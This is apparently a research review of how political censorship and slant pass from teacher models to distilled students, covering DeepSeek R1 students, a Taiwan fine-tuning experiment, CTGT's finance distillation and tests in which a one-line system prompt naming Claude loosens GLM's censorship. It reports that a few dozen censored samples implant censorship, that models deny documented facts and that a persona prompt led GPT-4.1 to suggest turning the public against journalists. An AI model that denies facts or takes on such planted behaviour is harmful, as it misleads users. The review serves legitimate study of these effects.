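The largest of the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Three tests of its political censorship gave very different results. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in 0.15% of its answers. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that it refused to discuss Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The American AI search company Perplexity reports in *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* that DeepSeek's model scored 80.53 for "China Censorship", apparently on a scale from 0 to 100.

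### Six students and 10,030 questions

Naseh and colleagues gave all six students their 10,030 English questions, all of which R1 censors. The students answered almost all of them:

| Student | Censored without reasoning | Censored after some reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
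| Llama 8B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

These rates correspond to 15–30 answers per model. R1 normally skips its reasoning when it censors an answer, but nearly all the students' censored answers came after some reasoning, which was not always coherent.

In one case, a user asked how questions about Tiananmen Square were affecting "our virtual citizen credits". In the part of the response meant for reasoning, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, an assistant developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and referred the user to the official documentation. It then refused in exactly the words R1 had used when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The introduction was unrelated to the question and looks like an answer to "Who are you?". DeepSeek's training set included "self-cognition" samples, so the student may have joined two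 memorised answers.

The wording of the students' answers is better evidence of inheritance than the censorship rates, because Alibaba and Meta probably did not teach their models to introduce themselves as DeepSeek-R1. Most of the students' censored answers concerned the Tiananmen massacre, as did most refusals by DeepSeek-V3, whose fine-tuning data DeepSeek partly reused for the students. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that DeepSeek's training set contained some censored answers, but did not investigate further.

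The inherited share is still tiny. R1 censors all of these questions, so a student that censors 0.30% of them would have a share of 0.003 if its base model censored none, and a smaller share if the base censored a few.

### An audit without a fixed list of questions

Rager and colleagues designed an audit to find which subjects a model refuses to discuss, without starting from a fixed list. They use prefilling to get the model to name subjects it avoids, then use each one to find others. They then test each candidate separately, without prefilling. The model writes six requests about the subject and responds to them, and the subject counts as refused if the model fails in at least half of the cases.

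They first tried the audit on Tulu-3-8B, an open model with published safety training data. The audit recovered about 83% of the 36 topics that the developers had trained the model to refuse. Asking the model directly what it refuses recovered 77%, so the audit seemed to add little on this model. On the 70-billion-parameter R1 student, however, direct questions revealed none of the political subjects that the audit found.

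The student refused subjects in every group that Rager and colleagues classified as sensitive to the party, including Tibet and Xinjiang, the Chinese political system, censorship and the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, nor Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused any of these groups, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training. The student also refused some subjects unrelated to China that Llama accepted, such as drug use and academic dishonesty, so the training seems to have made it more likely to refuse in general.

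Like R1, the student often ended its reasoning as soon as it began. Rager and colleagues looked for this in a balanced set of 300 responses. It occurred in 96% of the refusals, but 40% of the responses in which it occurred were not refusals. Some of these were short replies to harmless questions, and some were longer answers that followed the party's official positions, much like R1's recitations.

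Skipping the reasoning does not seem to cause many refusals by itself. When Rager and colleagues made the student skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, the student refused only three, including one about types of tea. Missing reasoning is mainly a sign that the model is about to give a stock answer.

### Why the two results differ

The audit searches for refusals, so it can't show how common they are in ordinary use. A model could refuse nearly every request about a few subjects and still have a very low overall refusal rate. But this explains only part of the difference. If refusals are independent and the rate is 0.15%, the chance of a model refusing at least three of six requests about one subject is less than one in ten million. Refusals do cluster by subject, but Rager and colleagues found them across a broad range of subjects, and many of the questions in R1dacted concern those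 same subjects.

The definitions don't explain much of the difference in results either. Naseh and colleagues specifically looked for the kind of refusal that Rager and colleagues found, one without reasoning, and recorded none in this student.

Indirect wording can't account for the student's low rate of censorship. About 90% of the questions in R1dacted came from posts on Reddit and Twitter, which may be less direct than the requests in the audit. But GPT-4o wrote the remaining 1,030 or so, and these were plain questions about sensitive people and events. Even if all 15 of the student's censored answers came from this group, it would have censored only about 1.5% of the plain questions.

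A better explanation may be that the two teams ran the student differently. The software that runs a reasoning model can let the model skip its reasoning or can start the reasoning for it. When Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning themselves, R1 fully answered 97.86% of 10,030 questions that it had previously censored. It still censored the other 215, and in 202 of those it refused after reasoning.

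The students' results follow the same pattern. They rarely censored their answers, and they did some reasoning before nearly every answer they censored. If the software that Naseh and colleagues used started the students' reasoning automatically, it would have prevented most of the censorship before the researchers could count it. The student that Rager and colleagues audited could evidently skip its reasoning, because it did so in almost every refusal. This explanation is only an inference from the pattern, but it would be easy to test by giving the student the same 10,030 questions with and without an automatic start to its reasoning.

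Numerical precision can also change the result. Perplexity retrained this student to remove the censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the retrained model refused to discuss political subjects when they ran it with its weights rounded to 8 bits, but not at its normal precision.

### Refusals, evasions and falsehoods

Perplexity's score of 80.53 comes from a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. This is a broader definition of censorship than the one in R1dacted, which covered only refusals and recitations. The student may also be more censored in other languages than in English, the only language R1dacted tested.

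If we treat the score as a percentage and assume that the Llama base would have scored 0, the inherited share is at least 0.81, because R1 can have scored at most 100. In R1dacted the share for the same student was at most 0.0015. Perplexity had a commercial reason to prefer a high score, because it published the score to show how much its retraining had improved the model. But that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

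Casademunt and colleagues considered using this student in their study of models that hold more knowledge than their answers reveal, but left it out because it made false statements at a significantly lower rate than R1. They suggest that the rate may be lower because DeepSeek distilled R1 into an uncensored Llama model.

Their observation doesn't contradict the audit, because a model that refuses or evades a question hasn't said anything false. The student may have inherited much of R1's reluctance to discuss these subjects but less of its tendency to state the party's version as fact. That would fit the results of Rager and colleagues, Perplexity, and Casademunt and colleagues, but none of them compared refusals, evasions and falsehoods in this student on the same questions.

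### Thirty answers about Taiwan

The R1 students' censorship is hard to trace because outsiders can't see how many censored answers DeepSeek's training set contained. Naseh and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled that number. They added as many as 30 of R1's recitations about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning samples that other researchers had assembled for distillation. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba assistant, on the combined set for five passes. To test the result, they asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan that R1 had given censored answers to, and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the fine-tuned model censored its answers too.

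After training with ten recitations, which made up about 1% of the data, the model censored 82% of its answers. After training with 30, it censored 191 of 200, or 95.5%. We can't calculate the exact inherited share without knowing how often the model censored answers before training on the recitations, and a Qwen model may already have censored some. But even if it had already censored half of its answers, the inherited share would be (95.5 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.91.

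The censorship had little effect on the model's other abilities:

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MATH 500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 reasoning samples | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| The same plus 10 on Taiwan | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| The same plus 30 on Taiwan | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the increase from 16.7% to 20.0% is one more correct answer. The decrease on MATH 500 could also be chance, although every version with Taiwan samples scored somewhat lower than the version without them. A developer who checked only these scores would have no reason to suspect the model had become censored.

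As Naseh and colleagues added more Taiwan samples, the model also censored more of their 200 test questions from ten other sensitive categories. It increasingly answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. Those answers were not necessarily wrong, but the model had evidently learned the format of R1's censored answers as well as their content, and used that format even on questions that weren't sensitive.

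The form of the samples mattered more than which ones were chosen. Ten recitations covering different aspects of Taiwan led to 84.5% censorship, compared with 82% for ten chosen at random, a difference of five answers. When Naseh and colleagues replaced the ten recitations with one fixed refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%. They suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. For the same reason, student models may pick up the filter messages of Chinese chat services especially easily.

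The experiment doesn't show how many censored answers a much larger training set would need to have the same effect. If the effect depends on their proportion, DeepSeek's set of 804,745 samples would need about 8,000 to match ten in this experiment. If it depends on their number, a few dozen might be enough. The experiment also covered only one main topic and one student, from a Chinese developer.

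### Teaching finance with DeepSeek

In July 2026 CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether censorship passes to a student when the training data has nothing to do with China. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the experiment online in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the main student was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT wanted the student to get better at financial calculations such as pricing options.

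CTGT did not train the student to copy DeepSeek's answers. According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, the training worked like this:

1. GPT-OSS tried to solve a finance problem, and CTGT located the first mistake in its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek wrote a short hint, which CTGT inserted at that point.
3. GPT-OSS continued from the hint, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens of its own corrected reasoning.

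For comparison, CTGT trained another copy of GPT-OSS the same way but had GPT-OSS write the hints itself. This is a good control because the two copies were meant to differ only in which model wrote their hints.

To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about something comparable elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 scores from humans. CTGT has published the prompts, scoring rules and code under the name LineageEval.

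The pairs make it possible to separate political censorship from general weakness. A model that gives poor answers about every famine will do badly on both prompts, whereas a censored one will do worse on the prompt about China. Penligent gives the following averages for how much the models avoided or distorted the relevant facts, with higher scores meaning worse answers:

| Model | Prompts about China | Matched prompts | Gap |
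|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with its own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The listed gaps differ from the differences between the two columns by up to 0.05. The figures also conflict slightly with Gorlla's statement that every student stayed within one point of its base. The student with DeepSeek's hints is 1.82 points from its base, although it moved away from DeepSeek's censorship.

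The inherited share is (−1.39 − 0.43) / (45.45 − 0.43), or about −0.04. It is also about −0.04 when measured from the copy that wrote its own hints. Both values are close enough to zero that the minus sign probably means nothing. If Gorlla's figure is right instead, the share is between −0.02 and 0.02.

### What the finance experiment can show

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* illustrates the result with a question about the detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence that the camps existed, while the student answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But the student started as an OpenAI model with almost no sign of this censorship. Because the censorship was never in the student's weights, CTGT didn't undo it, and the result doesn't show that it can be removed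 from DeepSeek's own model.

The main objection in the discussion of Gorlla's post was that the result was obvious. None of the training data touched on subjects sensitive in China, and one commenter compared the experiment to expecting a dataset about forestry to pass on censorship. A reply pointed out that this material was left out on purpose. If CTGT had included DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen, the student could have copied them, and the experiment would not have tested indirect transfer.

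The reply is right about the design, but the post's title is much broader than the experiment can support. Gorlla also argued that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, so the result applies in practice. That is reasonable for a company that trains its student only on finance problems, but the result is little evidence of what happens when a developer uses DeepSeek's answers to teach general conversation.

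Another problem is that the student received very little from DeepSeek. Penligent lists 220 training prompts, 176 examples built on the student's own reasoning and 181 completions for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek supplied only short hints in the part of the training that differed between the two copies. The copy that wrote its own hints improved almost as much at finance, so DeepSeek's contribution made little difference even to the skill CTGT was trying to teach. It is therefore unsurprising that DeepSeek's contribution did not change the student's politics.

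Another commenter objected to the choice of teacher, saying that DeepSeek V4 answers much like Claude and ChatGPT once a user gets around its interface's filter. CTGT's measurements contradict this. CTGT ran the models itself because OpenRouter had blocked some of the prompts, and V4 Flash still had a 45-point gap.

As Semafor notes, CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not transfer. The two models also come from different developers, and hidden signals in training data transfer less easily between models with different starting weights. Gorlla expects transfer to be most likely from one Chinese model to another, and plans to test a Qwen student next.

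Trump administration officials are considering how to handle Chinese open models, and one fear is that widespread use could gradually spread Beijing's worldview. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that this research calls into question whether banning the models makes sense. Gorlla said that financial firms hesitate to use them partly because inherited censorship might affect, for example, how a model describes risk in the Chinese property market. CTGT's political questions don't settle that worry, because testing it would require questions about China's economy, a subject that lies between what the student learned and the political topics CTGT tested.

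### When harmless answers were enough

Another experiment from July 2026 found much more transfer, even though its training data also contained almost nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from Meta, as the student. The teacher answered 20,000 prompts that had the same mix of subjects as the data used to train OLMo 3 as an assistant. Conmy then fine-tuned the student on the answers, using low-rank adaptation and a high learning rate.

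A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 samples as containing China-sensitive content, and Conmy removed them. To test the student, Conmy used the 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues and measured the share of documented facts that each model actively denied. The teacher denied about 44%, the untrained Llama model about 1%, and the student about 35%.

The inherited share is (35 − 1) / (44 − 1), or 0.79. The untrained Llama model's 1% may be too low a baseline, because that model had never learned to answer questions as an assistant. Teaching a small model to answer confidently could make it contradict more facts, whatever the teacher's politics. But Conmy reports only about 5% for the honest comparison models, and using that figure as the baseline still gives a share of 0.77.

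Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. When Qwen answered them, the student's rate rose to 48%, slightly above the teacher's. When Gemma, a more honest model from Google, answered the same prompts, the rate fell to about 5%. These samples made up about 3% of the data, about the same share as the 30 recitations in the Taiwan experiment.

The classifier may have missed the content responsible for the 35%. Conmy mentions early follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente, which suggests that more general political material might be the cause. A student could learn something about Qwen's politics from an answer about human rights or the role of government that doesn't mention China. If so, the censorship passed through political text that the filter's definition didn't cover, rather than through harmless text.

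Conmy and CTGT both kept sensitive Chinese subjects out of the training data, but they tested different things. Conmy's student learned from 20,000 complete answers on a wide range of subjects, while CTGT's learned from a few hundred finance examples, many of them written mostly in the student's own words. The students also differed greatly in size, and CTGT's had already been through a full round of assistant training, which may have made its political behaviour harder to change.

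### When to expect transfer

The best predictor of whether a student becomes censored on a subject is whether its training data contains censored answers about it. In the Taiwan experiment, ten censored answers changed most of the model's answers on that subject. When the data includes questions about China, the choice of model to answer them also matters a great deal. Conmy's student became as censored as its teacher when trained on Qwen's answers to the 660 prompts, but was mostly honest when trained on Gemma's. A developer who distils a Chinese model could therefore keep its answers about mathematics and get answers about politics from another source.

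Without such answers, the amount and variety of the teacher's text seem to matter. DeepSeek's training set for the R1 students was closer to Conmy's than to CTGT's, since it included many general samples as well as mathematics and code. This suggests that the R1 students inherited a noticeable amount of censorship. The results from Rager and colleagues and from Perplexity fit this expectation better than the 0.15% in R1dacted.

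An uncensored base protects a student less than Casademunt and colleagues' explanation might suggest. Conmy's student and the 70-billion-parameter R1 student both started from Llama models, and both became censored to some extent. Conmy had first tried Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the student, but the results were less meaningful because that model already showed a good deal of the censorship. CTGT will have the same problem if it uses a Qwen model.

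To find out why the finance experiment showed no transfer, CTGT could train GPT-OSS-120B on 20,000 of DeepSeek's answers to general questions, again with the sensitive Chinese subjects removed. If that student stayed as uncensored as its base model, something about the pairing of models probably prevented transfer in the finance experiment. If it began to deny or avoid facts about China, the narrow finance data would be the more likely reason for the earlier result.

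## Political slant that involves no refusal

A student model can answer every political question, deny no facts and still favour one side. This slant is a consistent lean in what the model asserts, stresses or leaves out. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that one-sided framing and selective evidence can bias an answer "even when individual facts are correct".

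Newspapers do the same thing. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives the example of a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper wrote that only half of respondents considered ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. Both figures were correct, but the newspaper left out the 19% who thought ARD was conservative.

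A writer can also create a slant without omitting anything. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims". Swapping the two halves makes the speech sound better without changing the facts.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks whether China's claims in the South China Sea are legitimate. These are three possible answers, all invented:

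| Type of answer | What the model writes | How a tester can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It can't discuss this subject. | Search for stock phrases |
| Recitation | China has indisputable sovereignty over the islands and the waters around them. | Compare the answer with official statements |
| Slant | Several accurate paragraphs about old Chinese maps, Chinese fishing in the area and China's talks with its neighbours | Know what is missing |

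The third answer leaves out a 2016 ruling in which an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights across most of that sea. A model from an American developer could slant its answer the other way, by explaining the ruling at length without mentioning that the tribunal didn't decide who owns the islands. Either answer would pass a fact check, so a developer who removes refusals and false statements from a teacher's answers would keep both.

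A single answer may also be one-sided by chance, so a tester needs many answers to show a consistent lean. Phan and colleagues compare answers in pairs, as CTGT did for China. They use topics that are counterparts in political debate, such as Obama and Reagan, and have the model argue for and against each. A judge model then checks the answers for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats on only one side.

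GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for equal treatment in tone and framing, compared with 33.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 25.2% for xAI's Grok 4.3. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was not an outlier on these topics. The scores don't measure which side a model favours. A model can also score well by being equally evasive about both sides, so Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The estimate is compatible with GPT-5.5's low score, because most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics and OpenAI graded answers one at a time.

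### Forced choices and open answers

Many early studies gave models political quizzes written for people. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 of them, ten times each, to 24 chat models, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the models scored left of centre on most of the quizzes, but most scored as moderate on the Nolan Test.

A quiz makes the model choose from fixed answers, which it might never do in an ordinary conversation. About a third of GPT-4's responses were invalid, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. When a response was invalid, Rozado repeated the question, up to ten times. Critics have compared these tests to a spinning arrow because the results vary each time. Rozado replies that the scores changed little when the models retook the tests. This is a good answer, but even a stable quiz score can differ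 from the slant of a model's essays.

Quizzes are especially unreliable for pretrained base models. The five base models Rozado tested scored near the centre, about where random answers would have put them, and 42% of their responses were invalid. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a very mild left lean in base models using three other methods, while the quizzes again put them near the centre. If a quiz wrongly places a student's base model at the centre, a lean the student already had will look as if it came from the teacher.

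Chat models also lean left in more open-ended tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored models on role-play over several turns, using a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of eight models scored between +19 and +39, and Grok had no statistically significant lean.

### Judges with their own leanings

Open-ended answers are usually graded by a language model, whose own political slant may affect which answers it rates as balanced. OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5, and Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to score a group of models that included GPT-5.5. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers along with those of other models.

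Developers can check a judge against others. Anthropic found that Claude and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar test agreed in 85%. The judges differed most over Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer was clearly more persuasive or better argued, and Claude marked those pairs as uneven. A test for slant has to detect such differences. Judges that agree aren't necessarily neutral, since two models trained on similar text may share a lean.

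Distillation can make a model a less independent judge, as it may be too lenient towards other models derived from its teacher. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had models choose the better of two answers before and after fine-tuning. Mixtral, a French model, chose answers from Llama-based models 4.4 percentage points more often after training on Llama 2's answers, but 0.7 points less often after training on its own.

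### The choice of a neutral reference

A tester who says that a model leans one way has to name a reference point, which could be the midpoint of a scale, a group of other models or the opinions of users. Andrew Hall and two coauthors used the opinions of users and found that people overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

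The scores in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) show how much the reference matters. On China's claims in the South China Sea, the French model Mistral Small scored −0.46, where negative scores are apparently more favourable to China. The five American models averaged +0.14 and the five Chinese ones −0.94. If the measured slant is the model's score minus the reference, the results are:

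| Reference | Reference score | Measured slant of Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | 0 | −0.46 |
| Average of the American models | +0.14 | −0.60 |
| Average of the Chinese models | −0.94 | +0.48 |

Mistral Small leans towards China by the first two references and away from China by the third, although its answers are the same throughout.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures only how far one model differs from a set of others, and doesn't claim that any model is neutral. All of its comparison models except two versions of DeepSeek-R1 come from outside China. The method can't detect a slant that all the models share. If every model had picked up ChatGPT's politics, for example, none would stand out.

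The choice matters less for inheritance. If r is the reference score, subtracting it from the scores of teacher, student and base leaves the inherited share unchanged:

[(S − r) − (B − r)] / [(T − r) − (B − r)] = (S − B) / (T − B)

A tester can measure inherited slant without deciding what neutral means, as long as the score records which way a model leans as well as how far. For example, if a base model scored +0.3 and its student scored −0.3, a test that recorded only distance from the midpoint would show no change, even though the student had moved by 0.6.

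### Did ChatGPT's leaning spread to other models?

Rozado suggested that ChatGPT's political preferences might have "percolated" into other models through training data that ChatGPT had written. That would explain why models from so many developers leaned the same way. But he thought it would be surprising if all 24 models had been trained on such data, or on enough of it to determine their politics. He didn't test the idea by training another model on ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

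He showed that fine-tuning can change a model's politics. One copy of GPT-3.5 trained on about 34,000 left-leaning passages moved left, and another trained on about 32,000 right-leaning ones moved right. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the passages in both sets. Explicitly political text can therefore override the usual lean of the model that wrote it, but the experiment didn't test whether a model picks up that lean when trained on ordinary answers.

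The models could also have learned their politics from the web. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to sort samples of the training data for three open model families into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. The pretraining data contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was highest in the data for Pythia, which dates from before ChatGPT, so the imbalance can't have started with ChatGPT's answers. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

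The ratios were much higher in OLMo 3's post-training data: 6.28 to 1 for supervised fine-tuning and 4.46 to 1 for a later stage that trains on preferred and rejected answers. Other assistants could have had some influence here, but Ceron and colleagues did not separate text written by models from text written by people. The OLMo 3 base model already took the same side as the finished assistant on the policy issues they tested. Across eight such issues, the positions in the training data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88. That is consistent with the slant originating in pretraining, but as Ceron and colleagues say, it doesn't establish a cause.

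### Experiments with model-written data

Shimabucoro and colleagues tested whether training on ordinary model-written answers changes a student model's social biases. They had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each answer 52,000 everyday prompts, then trained three students (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral) on each set of answers. Training Llama 2 7B and Mixtral on their own answers provided a baseline for the effect of fine-tuning itself.

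One student's overall social-bias score changed by 36% relative to its starting value, and another's score for bias about disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%. But the students did not consistently move towards their teachers, and some became less biased after learning from a more biased model, so a large change alone doesn't show that a student inherited its teacher's bias. The study also didn't measure political views.

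In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies with various kinds of gender bias, then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of these and real biographies. The model-written share was 0% (the control), 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. With biased text in the mixture, the model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. In most conditions, the gap between the salaries it recommended for men and women also widened.

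The total stayed at 3,600 biographies, so each model-written one replaced a real one, and losing real text could account for some of the effect. The direction of the effect also depended on the model. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o mini and 89,600 biographies, half of them biased, its recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. The main experiment trained a model on its own writing, so it is weak evidence about what one developer's model passes to another's.

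Repeated training on model-written text doesn't reliably strengthen a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues trained successive models on their predecessors' output. When that output consisted of documents, traits such as a mystical, effusive tone or pessimism about Nvidia's shares grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. Political bias may be different, since Roe and colleagues mention an earlier study in which it grew in GPT-2. However, in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), models trained repeatedly on political tweets produced more neutral tweets over time.

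The most direct test of inherited political slant is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, and trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on some of these questions, varying the mix of the two parties' answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the Democratic share of the answers that matched either party ranged from almost zero to 99% across the copies. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B then served as teachers for smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The students acquired their teachers' preferences even though the distillation data contained no explicit opinion questions.

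This design has a good control, because teachers that started from the same model and differed only in the political mixture can be compared directly. But some of the teachers were far more partisan than an ordinary assistant, and the test used multiple-choice answers, so the results don't show that a student would write slanted essays after learning from ChatGPT or Claude. The data may also have contained political wording outside the opinion questions, as Conmy's apparently harmless data may have done.

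There is therefore much less evidence for inherited slant than for inherited refusals. In the Taiwan experiment, ten refusals were enough to make a student censor nearly all its answers on the subject, and the censored answers were easy to count. Conmy's student picked up a political trait without refusing, but a tester can check its denials against a list of facts. None of the studies of slant compared the politics of open answers from two students, one trained on a commercial assistant's everyday answers and the other on human answers to the same prompts. Zhong used that comparison for names, and it would work equally well for an American or a Chinese teacher.

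## Whether a borrowed name brings different politics and conduct

A student model that calls itself Claude may have picked up only the name, or it may also have picked up Claude's way of writing, its answers about China or its honesty. A tester can check the name in seconds, so the name would be a convenient indicator if it predicted these other traits.

### Three hypotheses

The model may have learned only to answer "Claude" when asked who it is, with no effect on the rest of its behavior. It may instead have learned Claude as a second character, with its own manner and opinions, alongside its default assistant. This would fit Marks and colleagues' idea that a model learns many characters in pretraining and the context selects one. Or Claude's manner may have merged into the default character, so that there is no separate Claude for a prompt to bring out.

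These hypotheses predict different results when someone adds "You are Claude" to the system prompt:

| Hypothesis | Behaviour by default | Behaviour under the name Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Only a label | Unlike Claude's | Same as default |
| A second character | Unlike Claude's | Closer to Claude's |
| Merged into the default | Like Claude's | Same as default |

Changing the name a model is given can reveal a second character, but it can't show whether the model has only taken Claude's name or has also merged Claude's character into its own. To find out, a tester has to compare the model's default behaviour with Claude's and look for similarities specific to Claude, because most well-trained assistants have a good deal in common.

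The name a model gives itself is a poor guide to how it will behave. In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Every version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had learned the character from examples in its prompt declined to help, while the version with a two-sentence system prompt suggested turning the public against the journalists.

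### Seven models and one line of text

Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim applied the same approach to company names in a study published on 24 July 2026, according to TechFeed. They changed only the system prompt, adding one line such as "You are Claude, a large language model from Anthropic". They tested three Chinese models (Zhipu's GLM 5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B) and four others (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B). GLM 5.2 came out in June and was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI (2026).

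The researchers ran four kinds of test:

- **Identity:** They asked the models directly and indirectly who they were, ten times per question.
- **Censorship:** They asked factual questions about six subjects that are sensitive in China, and collected 48 answers for each pairing of a model with a name.
- **Lying:** They used five scenarios in which the user promises a reward for a lie, with 30 to 120 answers per pairing. The scenarios followed tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.
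- **Other behaviour:** They tested refusals, flattery, personality questionnaires and economic games. Only GLM took the full set, under 13 versions of the prompt, while Kimi took just the questionnaires.

GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The name "Claude" in an answer might bias GPT-4.1 in its favor, so the researchers hid the names and had the lying answers judged again, which hardly changed the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-4.1 on 98.4% of the censorship verdicts and 94–99% of the lying verdicts.

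Models that accepted a new name sometimes changed other claims to match. For example, they changed their stated knowledge cutoff date, though their actual knowledge stayed the same.

### Answers about China

| Model | Uncensored answers by default | Uncensored answers under the name Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 17% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% of those that got past a filter | 0% of those that got past a filter |
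| The four American models | Above 95% | Above 95% |

The American models stayed above 95% even under the names GLM and DeepSeek, so a Chinese name did not make an uncensored model censor itself.

A second character would explain GLM's result, but Claude's name may work mainly because Anthropic is American. The researchers also tried prompts that gave GLM's developer a location. GLM gave uncensored answers 62–81% of the time when told its developer was Western, and 27% of the time when told its developer was in Beijing. The name Claude produced only about two more uncensored answers out of 48 than the best Western prompt. GLM seems to have learned that Chinese and Western companies' assistants answer these questions differently.

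AI-Radar reports that a Reddit user had noticed something similar in the earlier GLM-5. Telling the model to be Claude changed its style and loosened some of its censorship, while nonsensical instructions did not. The effect therefore probably doesn't come from odd instructions in general, but another Western company's name might also have produced it.

Zhipu's service also had a filter that sometimes cut off an answer partway through. The filter wasn't the main cause of the difference, because GLM itself wrote fluent but evasive answers by default and detailed ones under Claude's name.

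Six subjects are a small sample, however many answers the researchers collect on each. GLM's 17% is eight answers out of 48. If the researchers collected eight answers on each subject, GLM could have answered freely every time on one subject and evaded the other five. The change from 17% to 85% is too large to dismiss, but it is weak evidence about subjects that weren't tested.

The kind of request matters too. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting various claims. All the Chinese models except GLM 5.2 were 55–78 percentage points less likely to do this for well-founded claims critical of China than for matched harmless ones. The 17% comes only from direct questions, so it can't serve as a general measure of GLM's censorship.

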